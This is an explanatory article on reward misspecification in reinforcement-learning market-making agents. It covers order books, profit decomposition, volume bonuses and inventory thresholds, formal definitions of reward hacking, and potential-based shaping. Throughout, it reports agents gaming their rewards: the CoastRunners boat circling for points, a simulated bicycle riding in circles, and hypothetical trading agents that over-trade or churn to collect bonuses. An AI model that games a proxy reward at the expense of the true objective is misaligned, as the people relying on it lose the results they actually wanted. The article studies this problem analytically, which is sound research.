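# Reward misspecification in trading agents: volume bonuses and inventory thresholds

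## How a market-making agent earns money and how it is rewarded

A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell an asset and earns the gap between the two prices. Computer programs now do most of this work, and researchers train some of them by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The designer has to write the reward as a formula. If the formula rewards something other than what the designer wants, a mismatch usually called reward misspecification, training can produce an agent that scores well but trades badly.

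Two reward terms used in market making show reward misspecification in a form simple enough to calculate. A volume bonus rewards the agent for each unit, or each unit of value, that it trades. An inventory threshold lets the agent hold the asset without penalty up to a cutoff. *IMM* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes both in its reward for an agent that trades futures. How either term affects an agent depends on how a market maker makes money.

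### The order book

Most modern exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a running list of the offers that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order names a quantity and the worst price its owner will take, and it waits in the book. A market order trades at once against the best limit orders waiting there. Suppose the book for some share looks like this, and a market-making agent owns part of the two best queues:

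| Side | Price | Shares waiting | Of which the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | €100.20 | 700 | none |
| Sell | €100.10 | 600 | 200, at the front |
| Buy | €100.00 | 500 | 200, at the back |
| Buy | €99.90 | 800 | none |

The mid-price, here €100.05, is halfway between the best buying price and the best selling price. Traders use it as a working estimate of what the share is worth. The agent's half-spread, the distance from the mid-price to each of its own prices, is 5 cents.

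Orders at the same price trade in order of arrival. If someone sells 350 shares with a market order, the first 300 go to the orders ahead of the agent's and the other 50 go to the agent. That execution is a fill, and a partial one because 150 shares of the agent's order remain. If the agent bought those 50 shares at €100.00 and then sells them to a buyer at €100.10, it earns €5. Quotes further from the mid-price earn more per round trip. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2018) gives the example of a trader who quotes 99.50 and 101.00 and makes 150 on 100 units, provided that both orders fill.

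Nothing guarantees the second fill. Until it comes the agent has an inventory of 50 shares, and if the price drops by 30 cents in the meantime it loses €15, three times what the round trip would have paid. This is inventory risk. (Inventory can also be negative, when the agent has sold more than it bought, and then a rising price does the damage.)

Fills are also not random, because some of the people who trade with the agent know better than it does where the price is going. The loss from trading with them is called adverse selection. The effect is also partly mechanical. The best buying price cannot drop below €100.00 while the agent's order to buy at that price remains, so a fall in the price always fills that order first. If the price rises instead, the order may stay unfilled, and the agent misses the gain.

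Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, measured fill rates with real orders. For a week in February 2024, they kept a minimum-sized order at the best price on each side of Binance's main Bitcoin futures market, ignoring all forecasts and cancelling an order only when the price moved away from it. Of 232,897 orders, 127,051 filled, or about 55%. The rate fell as low as 30% for orders that joined a long queue facing a short one, and passed 90% for orders in a very short queue facing a very long one. But a short buying queue facing a long selling queue is also a sign that the price is about to fall, so the orders that fill most easily tend to lose money soon afterwards.

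A market maker can also earn rebates from the exchange. Many exchanges charge a fee to whoever sends the incoming order and pass part of it to the owner of the waiting order. In *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers*, Menkveld (2010) studied Chi-X, a European exchange that charged 0.30 basis points of the value traded and paid a rebate of 0.20 (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). On 200 shares at €100, that rebate comes to 40 cents, compared with €10 from the half-spread. Elsewhere the rebate can exceed the half-spread. On the Bitcoin market that Albers and colleagues studied, the gap between the best prices was almost always a single price step, worth about 0.03 basis points, while the exchange's most favoured traders received a rebate of 0.5 basis points.

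### How the agent learns

In reinforcement learning, at each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, chooses an action, and then receives a number, called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over a whole run, or episode. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026), the state includes the best prices, the length of the queues, recent trading, the agent's inventory and its places in the queues. Each action divides a fixed number of units among market orders, limit orders at several prices, and staying out of the market. Other designs are much coarser. For example, Spooner and Savani allowed ten actions: nine pairs of quotes and a market order that clears the inventory. The designer's intentions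 enter the training loop only through the reward and, in some systems, a set of examples to imitate.

### Profit in three parts

The obvious reward for a trading agent is profit. Since the agent usually holds some inventory, profit has to include what that inventory is worth, and mark-to-market profit does so: it is the change in cash plus the change in the value of the inventory at current prices. Write $z_t$ for the inventory at the start of a step and $p_t$ for the mid-price. During the step the agent sells $v^a$ units at price $p^a$ and buys $v^b$ units at price $p^b$. Its profit is

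$$\underbrace{p^a v^a - p^b v^b}_{\text{cash}} \;+\; \underbrace{z_{t+1}p_{t+1} - z_t p_t}_{\text{value of inventory}}.$$

The new inventory is the old one plus purchases minus sales, $z_{t+1} = z_t + v^b - v^a$. The change in the inventory's value therefore equals $z_{t+1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)$ plus $(v^b - v^a)\,p_t$. Put the second piece together with the cash, and the profit becomes

$$v^a(p^a - p_t) \;+\; v^b(p_t - p^b) \;+\; z_{t+1}(p_{t+1} - p_t).$$

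The agent's profit is the number of units it sells times how far the sale price is above the mid-price, plus the number it buys times how far the purchase price is below the mid-price, plus its inventory times the change in the mid-price.

Suppose the order book is again the one in the table and the agent starts the step with 100 shares. A buyer takes 100 shares from it at €100.10. Sellers then fill all the buy orders waiting at €100.00, which total 500 shares and include the agent's order for 200. The best buying price drops to €99.90, a new seller offers shares at €100.00, and the mid-price falls 10 cents to €99.95. The agent earned €5 on the sale (100 × €0.05) and €10 on the purchase (200 × €0.05), but the fall in the mid-price cost it €20 on the 200 shares it now holds, so it lost €5 over the step. Adding the changes in cash and inventory value gives the same result. Cash fell by €9,990,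 while the value of the inventory rose by €9,985, from €10,005 for 100 shares to €19,990 for 200.

The first two parts pay the agent for providing liquidity, that is, for standing ready to trade when others want to. Here they total €15 whichever way the mid-price moves during the step. The third part pays the agent for being right about the price. If the mid-price had risen by 10 cents after the same fills, this part would have been a gain of €20 and the step would have made €35. An agent with no fills can still earn the third part by holding shares that rise.

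The split values trades at the mid-price from the start of the step, but this choice is arbitrary. The mid-price at the end works equally well if the third part then counts only the inventory carried into the step. In the same example, the sale then earns €15, the purchase loses €10 and the inventory loses €10, which is again a total loss of €5. The loss from buying just before a price fall now counts in the purchase part instead of the inventory part. Menkveld splits profit this second way. Spooner and Savani do too, although their version adds up exactly only if "inventory" means the holding before the step's trades.

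Menkveld studied one large high-frequency trader in Dutch shares over 200 trading days in 2007 and 2008. The trader made an average of 1,397 trades per stock per day, about four in five of which were fills of its waiting orders. Per trade, it earned €1.55 from the spread after fees and lost €0.68 on its positions, leaving €0.88 (the figures are rounded). A market maker can lose money on its positions without forecasting badly, either because of adverse selection or because it offers slightly better prices to reduce its inventory.

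### The reward of Niu and colleagues

Designers rarely stop at profit. Cheridito and Weiss, for instance, subtract a charge for every unit of inventory, long or short, which makes profits steadier and on average lower. Niu and colleagues chose a different addition. Their agent, the Imitative Market Maker, trades futures contracts from the Shanghai Futures Exchange in a simulator built from historical data. It revises its orders every half second, for 10,800 steps, or an hour and a half of trading, per episode. At each step the reward is

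$$R_t = \text{PnL}_t \;+\; \beta\,(p^a v^a + p^b v^b) \;-\; \eta\,|z_t|\cdot\mathbf{1}(|z_t| > C),$$

where a step with several fills adds up their values. PnL stands for profit and loss. The second term is the volume bonus: a fraction $\beta$ of the value of everything the agent bought or sold. The third is the inventory penalty. The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals one when the condition in the brackets holds and zero otherwise, so the agent pays $\eta$ per unit held if its inventory, long or short, exceeds the constant $C$, and pays nothing if it does not.

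Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 basis points, the size of the Chi-X rebate, and $C$ is 500 shares. In the step above, the agent traded shares worth €30,010, so the bonus is 60 cents. Its inventory was well under the threshold, so the penalty is zero and the reward is −€5.00 + €0.60 = −€4.40. Once inventory exceeds the threshold, the penalty applies to the whole holding, not just the excess. If $\eta$ is one cent, the penalty per step is zero for 500 shares and €5.01 for 501 shares.

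Niu and colleagues print the profit term as the raw cash from trades plus $z_{t+1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)$, and the 2024 conference version of *IMM* has the same formula. This omits $(v^b - v^a)\,p_t$, the value of the units that the agent added to its inventory. Taken literally, the formula would score the worked step at −€10,010 instead of the true −€5, because it would count the money spent on shares as a loss. Over an episode that begins and ends with no inventory, the total error would be less extreme, but the formula would still count gains and losses from price changes twice. Niu and colleagues describe the term as realised plus floating profit, which fits ordinary mark-to-market profit, so the omission is probably a notation error.

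They include the bonus because, in their account, compensation from the exchange is a primary source of revenue for many market makers, and a firm needs volume to earn it. *Maker/taker pricing and high frequency trading*, a paper from the British government's Foresight programme, offers independent support, describing computer traders who post orders on both sides of the book mainly to collect rebates. The importance of the rebate varies with the exchange, though. At Chi-X, Menkveld's trader earned €2.38 from the spread on each filled waiting order and another €0.31 from the exchange, which was a useful supplement but far from its main income. With the Bitcoin market's fees and price steps, the rebate would matter more than the spread.

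Niu and colleagues penalize inventory only above a threshold because, they argue, advanced market makers may choose to hold some inventory to profit from clear trends while also earning the spread. A penalty from the first unit would discourage this. The idea goes back at least to Spooner and Savani, who say the same of the "more advanced" market maker in almost the same words, but offer no evidence and then designed rewards to discourage trend-following. The threshold suits Niu and colleagues' agent, whose state includes forecasts of the price trend over horizons from ten seconds to five minutes. Menkveld's trader, however, made 45 cents per trade on positions that lasted under five seconds and lost money overall on longer ones, most heavily on those that lasted between a minute and an hour. That is one firm in one market, and better forecasts might have made its longer positions profitable.

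Niu and colleagues let each user tune $\beta$ and $\eta$, so one design can serve firms with different preferences for volume and risk. The formula does not tie $\beta$ to any rebate an exchange actually pays.

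## When a reward term counts as misspecified

The formula that trains an agent is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true objective, which is what the designer wants from the agent, even if no one has written it down. The two are almost never identical, so a useful definition of misspecification has to exclude harmless differences. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. For policies, this means a proxy reward is misspecified if it scores one policy above another that the designer prefers.

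Many differences pass this test. Doubling every reward changes no ranking, and neither does giving the same total reward at different times. Cheridito and Weiss, for example, reward their agent at every step with the cash from filled orders plus the change in its inventory's value. They could have valued the leftover inventory only at the end. Over an episode the changes add up to the final value minus the starting value, so the total is the same, but the agent learns much sooner whether a purchase was a good one. This is called potential-based reward shaping. The extra reward is always the change in some quantity that depends only on the current state, so an agent that leaves a state and comes back to it gains no extra reward overall.

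### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a reward without that property. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

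DeepMind (2020) attributed the boat race failure to reward shaping that was not potential-based, so the points for targets changed which policy was optimal. The boat returns to its starting point each lap and keeps the points. Similarly, an agent with a volume bonus can buy 100 shares and sell them again, ending with the same position and two bonuses. Unlike in the boat race, an exchange may really pay the firm for those two trades, and whether the bonus is a mistake depends on whether it does.

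### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea of a changed ranking into a formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

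$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. A tie under one reward does not count as a disagreement.

Suppose a firm can run a selective policy, which trades only on good terms, or a busy one, which trades more and earns less per trade. The firm's true objective is daily profit including rebates, and its proxy reward is profit before rebates plus a bonus of 0.2 basis points of the value traded.

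| Per day | Selective | Busy |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | €1 million | €3 million |
| Profit before rebates | €100 | €80 |
| Proxy reward | 120 | 140 |
| True profit if the rebate is 0.2 basis points | €120 | €140 |
| True profit if the rebate is 0.15 basis points | €115 | €125 |
| True profit if the rebate is 0.05 basis points | €105 | €95 |

With a rebate of 0.05 basis points, the proxy is hackable relative to the true objective, because the busy policy scores higher on the proxy but earns less. The busy policy earns more only if the rebate exceeds 0.1 basis points.

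At 0.15 basis points the bonus is still too large, but the proxy ranks the two policies correctly. This is no longer enough if the agent may act at random. A third policy could decide each morning to trade like the busy policy with probability 90%, and otherwise stay out of the market. It would score 126 on the proxy, more than the selective policy's 120, but its expected true profit would be €112.50, less than the selective policy's €115.

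Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens almost always. They call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same score, and they call two rewards equivalent if both rank all policies in the same order. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one is trivial or the two are equivalent. The coin toss illustrates the main idea. Mixing the best policy with the worst in different proportions produces every score in between, under both rewards. The selective policy matches a 92% mixture on true profit but an 86% mixture on the proxy, so any mixture between those two scores higher than it on the proxy and lower on true profit. The same result holds for policies that must choose afresh at every step from the current state alone, though the proof is harder. It also holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic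 ones, are considered.

A finite list of policies does change the answer. If the firm chooses only among the selective policy, the busy policy and staying out, the generous bonus at a true rebate of 0.15 basis points cannot mislead it. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list, some reward exists that is safe without being trivial or equivalent to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the theorem, which fails when the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on one line. The theorem shows only that a safe reward exists, so a designer still has to check the one in use. A short menu of actions also doesn't make the list of policies finite, because an agent can mix even two actions in infinitely many proportions.

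By this standard nearly every proxy reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring disagreements below some tolerance. A hackable reward may not lead to any hacking in practice, and in the coin-toss example the loss is €2.50 a day. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from a base policy, such as the trading rules a firm already uses. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward while the base policy is acting. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

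Misspecification is a property of the formula, and it matters when the disagreement in ranking is large enough for the firm to care. Reward hacking happens during training, when the proxy reward goes up while performance on the true objective goes down. Suppose the rebate is 0.05 basis points and the firm starts from the selective policy. If training ends at the busy policy, the reward rises from 120 to 140 and the firm's profit falls from €105 to €95.

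### When a bonus or a cutoff is right

If the exchange pays 0.2 basis points, the bonus in the table is ordinary income. Leaving it out would misspecify the reward, because the selective policy would then score higher although the busy one earns more. But the bonus must match the rebate exactly. The profit term must not already include the rebate, and the bonus should cover only the trades that earn one, which on many exchanges excludes market orders. The bonus must also be calculated on the same basis as the rebate. Niu and colleagues reward their agent with a fraction of the value traded, whereas many American rebates are fixed amounts per share. A rebate of $0.0025 per share is 0.25 basis points on a $100 share and 2.5 basis points on a $10 share, so a bonus tuned to the first would be a tenth of the true rebate on the second.

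When the bonus exceeds the rebate, the excess raises the agent's reward but brings the firm no money. Any trade that is worthwhile only because of the excess loses the firm money. How many of these trades an optimal agent makes depends on how quickly extra trades become unprofitable.

A rebate that rises with monthly volume is harder, because no fixed bonus can match it. The SEC's *Volume-Based Exchange Transaction Pricing for NMS Stocks* (2023), a proposal by the American securities regulator to restrict such pricing, describes how it usually works. An exchange pays higher rebates to members whose average daily volume reaches set levels, typically a percentage of the whole market's volume. It works out each member's level at the end of the month and then starts again. (The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025.)

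Some exchanges set the levels in shares. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; MEMX LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2025), the MEMX exchange paid $0.0008 per share for hidden orders that waited in its book. The rebate rose to $0.0018 for members who averaged 1 million such shares a day, and to $0.0025 from 2 million. If the higher rate covers all of a member's hidden orders for the month, then over 21 trading days a member just short of 1 million a day earns about $16,800, and a member that just reaches it earns $37,800. A firm that needs 100,000 more shares on the last day could lose up to about 21 cents on each of them and still make money overall. The same trades a day later would only lose money, because the count would be back at zero. To account for this, the agent's state would have to include the firm's volume so far that month, and its reward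 would have to include the jump in rebates when the firm reaches the level. MEMX has since replaced these two levels with a flat $0.0025, which a fixed bonus per share can match, at least for members below the one higher level that remains.

Some firms may want volume for reasons other than rebates. *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations* (Vadori, Ardon and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at J.P. Morgan, says that real market makers also have goals such as a larger market share. The earlier *Towards a fully RL-based Market Simulator* (Ardon, Vadori and colleagues, 2021) uses a reward that puts weight $w$ on profit and $1-w$ on reaching a target market share. At $w = 0$, the agent pursues its target regardless of profit. An unprofitable trade can be the right one for a firm with such a goal.

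A volume bonus is a poor substitute for a market-share target. If the agent trades 100,000 shares on a day when the market trades a million, and 50,000 on a day when the market trades 200,000, its market share rises from 10% to 25% while its bonus halves. The reward used by Ardon and colleagues also penalises overshooting the target, whereas a volume bonus keeps growing as the agent trades more.

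This case exposes a weakness in the definition. If a firm can say after the fact that it wanted whatever its agent did, no reward ever counts as misspecified. Evidence of the firm's true objective therefore needs to be independent of the agent's behavior. Ideally, the firm would state before training how much profit it would give up for another percentage point of market share.

The inventory threshold can be correct for a similar reason. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the threshold is the largest inventory the market maker may hold, and the agent receives a penalty for exceeding it. If the firm has a real limit of 500 shares and does not care how much the agent holds below that, a reward with the cutoff at 500 matches what the firm wants. But a firm with that limit may still prefer holding no shares to holding 499. A penalty also does not stop an agent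 from exceeding the limit when it expects a large enough gain. A designer who wants a hard limit can impose it directly. The rule-based strategy that Niu and colleagues use as a teacher does roughly this by posting orders only on the side that would reduce inventory once it reaches the limit.

The same formula for a volume bonus or inventory threshold can therefore be right for one firm or month and wrong for another.

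### Other reasons an agent trades badly

An agent may lose money because its training failed, even if its reward is correctly specified. Skalse and colleagues note that the results of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, are often highly random and suboptimal. The first check is the agent's proxy score. An agent that has exploited its reward scores well on the proxy, while an agent that failed to learn scores badly, or scores very differently when training starts from another random seed. A stronger check is to train the same learner on the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in four simulated tasks outside finance, with five random seeds each. In all four, the typical agent did worse than the base policy when trained on the proxy and better when trained on the true reward, so the learning method did not cause the poor results. A trading firm could run the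 same comparison by setting the bonus to the rebate it receives.

A simulator that fills orders too easily can also teach an agent to trade too much. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this model exploitation and defines it in parallel with hacking, as one policy beating another in the simulator but losing to it in reality under the same reward. Small simulator errors can matter a great deal when the agent plans far ahead. By the paper's formula, if the simulator's probabilities are off by one percentage point and the agent looks about ten steps ahead, it can misrank two policies by at most about 8% of the largest possible total reward. At 100 steps, the worst case is about 50%. The firm can tell the two problems apart by placing small real orders, as Albers and colleagues did, and recomputing the proxy reward from the actual fills. The proxy reward will collapse in the live market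 if the simulator is at fault, but stay high while the firm loses money if the reward is at fault.

Overfitting to past trends produces a similar pattern across time, with a proxy reward that is high on the training data and drops on later data. Niu and colleagues trained one version of their agent on profit alone, with no bonus or penalty. It learned to chase trends with an inventory of more than 1,000 units, and they describe its results on later data as poor and highly variable. Overfitting is one explanation. Another is that a reward based only on profit gives an agent no reason to avoid risk, so the large positions may have been what the formula rewarded. Comparing the agent's profit in the training and test periods would help separate the two explanations, but their table of results covers only the test period.

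Finally, the firm may like risk. *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019) reports that three penalties each reduced the agent's average inventory and made its gains and losses on inventory steadier, and it treats the resulting agents as market makers with different preferences. Large positions alone therefore cannot show that a reward is wrong. A better test is to show the firm's managers two sets of daily results, one steady and one with larger average profits and much larger losses, without telling them which reward produced which. If they choose the volatile one and set aside enough capital to survive its bad days, the firm does want the risk.

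## How a bonus for each trade leads to over-trading

When the volume bonus exceeds the rebate, the firm's loss depends on how the agent sets its prices. A standard model of quoting gives the exact loss.

### The quoting model

The further the agent's price is from the mid-price, the fewer traders accept it. Suppose that fills arrive on each side of the book at the rate

$$\lambda(d) = A\,e^{-kd},$$

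where $d$ is the half-spread. $A$ is the rate of fills at the mid-price itself, and $k$ measures how quickly fills dry up with distance. If the agent moves its price out by $1/k$, its fills drop to 37% of what they were. The formula comes from a 2008 model by Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov. According to Law and Viens (2019), in *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model*, they took it from empirical studies of order books but left out price steps, queues, order sizes, fees and rebates. *Optimal Adaptive Market Making* (2026) still uses it, as a tractable approximation.

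Suppose also that each fill costs the agent $c$ in adverse selection, because on average the mid-price then moves against it by that much. Its true profit per unit of time, on one side of the book, is

$$\Pi(d) = A\,e^{-kd}\,(d-c).$$

A narrower half-spread $d$ brings more fills but less profit on each. The derivative of expected profit with respect to $d$ is $A e^{-kd}\,[1-k(d-c)]$, which is zero at the optimal half-spread, $d = 1/k + c$. At that half-spread, the agent earns $1/k$ per fill after covering its adverse selection cost $c$. *Optimal market making under partial information with general intensities* (2019) derives the same $1/k$ for a market maker who is indifferent to inventory risk, plus an adjustment if the price has a trend.

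Now add a bonus $b$ for each fill. The proxy reward is $A e^{-kd}(d-c+b)$, which is the old formula with $c-b$ in place of $c$, so the agent chooses

$$d = \frac{1}{k} + c - b.$$

Suppose a market-making agent receives a bonus $b$ for each trade, and its fill rate is proportional to $e^{-k\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the distance of its quote from the mid-price. The agent maximizes its reward by passing the whole bonus on to its counterparties, which reduces its true profit per trade from $1/k$ to $1/k - b$. The number of fills grows by a factor of $e^{kb}$, so total true profit is $e^{kb}(1-kb)$ times its maximum.

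For example, suppose $1/k$ is 2 cents and $c$ is 3 cents, so the best half-spread is 5 cents, as in the order book used earlier. Suppose also that the agent gets 100 fills an hour at that price, each for 100 shares.

| Bonus per share | $kb$ | Half-spread | Fills per hour | Proxy reward per hour | True profit per hour | True profit relative to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5 cents | 100 | €200 | €200 | 1 |
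| 0.2 cents | 0.1 | 4.8 cents | 111 | €221 | €199 | 0.995 |
| 1 cent | 0.5 | 4 cents | 165 | €330 | €165 | 0.82 |
| 2 cents | 1 | 3 cents | 272 | €544 | €0 | 0 |
| 3 cents | 1.5 | 2 cents | 448 | €896 | −€448 | −2.24 |
| 4 cents | 2 | 1 cent | 739 | €1,478 | −€1,478 | −7.39 |

The smallest bonus in the table is 0.2 basis points of a €100 share, the size used earlier to illustrate Niu and colleagues' reward. It increases fills by 11% and reduces profit by half a percent. The loss is small because the profit curve is flat at its top. For small bonuses, the fraction of profit lost is about $(kb)^2/2$, so doubling the bonus quadruples the loss. At $kb = 1$, the bonus equals the firm's entire original profit per fill, and the firm breaks even. Beyond that point, every fill loses money, yet the agent makes more fills as the bonus grows, and its reward rises throughout.

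Since $1/k$ is the net profit per fill at the best price, $kb$ is simply the bonus as a fraction of that profit, and a firm can estimate it from its accounts. The trader that Menkveld studied cleared €0.88 per trade and received €0.31 from Chi-X on each filled waiting order. If a firm with those figures counted the rebate twice by mistake, $kb$ would be about 0.35, and the model puts the cost at about 8% of profit. (This assumes that the firm was quoting at the model's optimum to begin with, which nobody has checked.)

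Some of what the model omits would make a bonus more harmful. For example, it ignores the price step. If the agent in the table can move its half-spread only in whole cents, a bonus below 0.54 cents changes nothing, because the extra fills don't make up for giving up a full cent. With a bonus of 0.6 cents, the agent cuts its half-spread from 5 cents to 4, and the firm loses 18% of its profit instead of the roughly 5.5% that the smooth formula gives. The model also holds the adverse selection cost $c$ constant. Albers and colleagues found that the orders which fill most easily tend to lose money soon afterwards, so an agent that chases fills may pay more than the average cost on the additional ones. Finally, the model ignores inventory risk. If purchases and sales arrive at random and the agent does nothing to balance them, its typical inventory grows with the square root of the number of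 fills, so the agent in the last row would carry about 2.7 times as much as the one in the first.

There is little direct evidence of how much a bonus for each trade increases trading. Niu and colleagues' agent made about 10% more fills when trained with the bonus than when trained on profit alone, but this difference is well within the variation in their results.

### When the exchange pays for fills

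If the exchange pays a real rebate $r$ per share, the firm's profit per fill is $d-c+r$ and the best half-spread becomes $1/k + c - r$. Everything above, including the table, still holds if we replace $b$ with $b-r$, the excess of the bonus over the rebate.

A bonus that is too small makes the agent trade too little, but this reduces profit less than making the bonus too large by the same amount. When $k(b-r)$ is $-0.5$, profit is 91% of its best value, compared with 82% at $0.5$. At $-1$ it is 74%, compared with zero at $1$. An agent with too small a bonus never loses money in this model, because $1-k(b-r)$ stays positive. If a designer is unsure of the rebate, a low guess is therefore safer.

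Exchanges pay market makers to get the extra trading. El Euch, Mastrolia and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal make-take fees for market making regulation*, worked out what an exchange should pay a market maker when the exchange collects a fee on every trade. Their market maker is risk-averse, unlike the one above, but its best half-spread has the same form, a constant minus $Z$. Here $Z$ is what one more fill is worth to the market maker beyond the half-spread, including the fill's effect on inventory risk. Each extra cent of $Z$ narrows the half-spread by a cent. In 5,000 simulated ten-minute sessions, their payment contract produced tighter spreads and more trades than no contract. *Analysis of the impact of maker-taker fees on the stock market* (2020) also reports narrower quotes at higher rebates, in a simulated market of many traders.

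In El Euch and colleagues' model, the exchange must offer the market maker a contract it will accept. A volume bonus in a reward function narrows the quotes in the same way, but no one compensates the firm for quoting them.

### Churning

So far every trade has needed someone else to accept the agent's price. An agent that can send market orders has a quicker way to collect bonuses. It buys at the best selling price and at once sells at the best buying price, ending where it began. Per share, it loses the spread $s$ and pays the fee $f$ twice, but it collects the bonus twice. The round trip raises its reward if

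$$2b > s + 2f.$$

This is pure churning, because the agent has no view on the price and provides no liquidity. In the earlier order book, the spread is 10 cents, and Chi-X's fee of 0.30 basis points comes to 0.3 cents on a €100 share. Churning therefore increases the reward once the bonus exceeds 5.3 cents per share traded. With a bonus of 6 cents, a round trip in 200 shares adds €2.80 to the reward and costs the firm €21.20. An agent that acts twice a second could do this 3,600 times an hour if other traders kept refilling the book.

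In that market, quoting too narrowly would wipe out the agent's quoting profit at 2 cents, long before the agent started to churn. Where spreads are very narrow, churning can start first. On the Bitcoin market that Albers and colleagues studied, the spread was about 0.03 basis points. A bonus of 0.2 basis points per trade would pay 0.4 on a round trip, so the agent would churn unless the fee was more than about 0.185 basis points per trade. If the agent can trade with its own waiting orders, which is called wash trading, it doesn't lose the spread.

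Paying the bonus only on waiting orders removes pure churning, because neither leg of that round trip earns a bonus. The agent can still churn more slowly by waiting for someone to fill its buy order, then selling the shares with a market order at the best buying price. On average that price has fallen by $c$ in the meantime, so the round trip costs $c+f$ and pays one bonus. In the example, this becomes worthwhile once the bonus reaches 3.3 cents.

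In *Liquidity Provision and Rebate Design in Option Markets*, by Cohen, Drake and colleagues (2026), the exchange pays the market maker for the time its orders are waiting, not for fills. It pays at least as much for an order that improves on the best price, because the aim is a narrower spread and not just more trades. Paying for waiting orders also suits options that rarely trade. El Euch and colleagues rejected payment for quotes because they expected fast traders to look for flaws in the contract, for example by posting and cancelling orders at a very high rate.

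### The bicycle that rode in circles

Churning is the same problem as the boat that circled for points, and researchers met it long before anyone applied deep learning to trading. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

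A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Over a run of $T$ steps almost everything cancels:

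$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] \;=\; \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero in the final state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's actions can't change its starting state, so every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

In lecture slides of the same title, Klassen (2016) illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth gains a point per loop and eventually earns more than the 100. If the designer instead adds the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal, a step back loses 4. The loop then loses 2 points, the same as any two steps did before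 the designer added anything. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the condition that, with no discounting, the extra reward around any cycle of states must add up to zero. His example of a failure is a robot footballer that gets a reward for reaching the ball and ends up touching it over and over without trying to score.

A volume bonus breaks the condition, since a round trip in 100 shares earns the agent a bonus of $200b$. Adding the day's trading volume $V$ to the state doesn't fix this. The bonus would then be the change in the potential $\Phi = bV$, but the potential must be zero at the end of the day, so the agent would have to give back every bonus it had collected.

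Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of extra reward can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. For example, if an agent must trade exactly 1,000 shares a day, a bonus per share adds the same amount to every policy's reward and does no harm. A market maker chooses how much it trades, so the bonus changes its quotes in the model above. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

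### A missing fee works like a bonus

A designer can create a volume bonus by accident. Suppose the firm pays a fee $f$ on every share the agent trades, but the reward leaves it out. The reward is then too high by $f$ per share traded, just as if it included a bonus of $f$. The agent quotes too narrowly by $f$, and profit after fees is $e^{kf}(1-kf)$ times its maximum. In the example, leaving out a fee of 1 cent costs the firm 18% of its profit. A simulator that understates adverse selection by 1 cent causes the same loss.

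Conversely, *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) points out that, in its model, a penalty on turnover (the amount an agent trades) is mathematically indistinguishable from a higher transaction cost. The only reason to keep the two separate is that the transaction cost describes the market, while the penalty describes a preference of the investor.

Omitting the fee from the reward is equivalent to setting $b=f$. This does not by itself make churning worthwhile, because the agent still loses the spread, and the churning condition becomes $2f > s+2f$, which is impossible. Some rewards also omit the spread, by counting only the change in the inventory's value at the mid-price. For a market order, that amounts to a bonus of $s/2+f$, which makes the two sides of the condition equal. Trading with market orders is then free under the reward, so any predicted price move,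 however small, justifies a trade.

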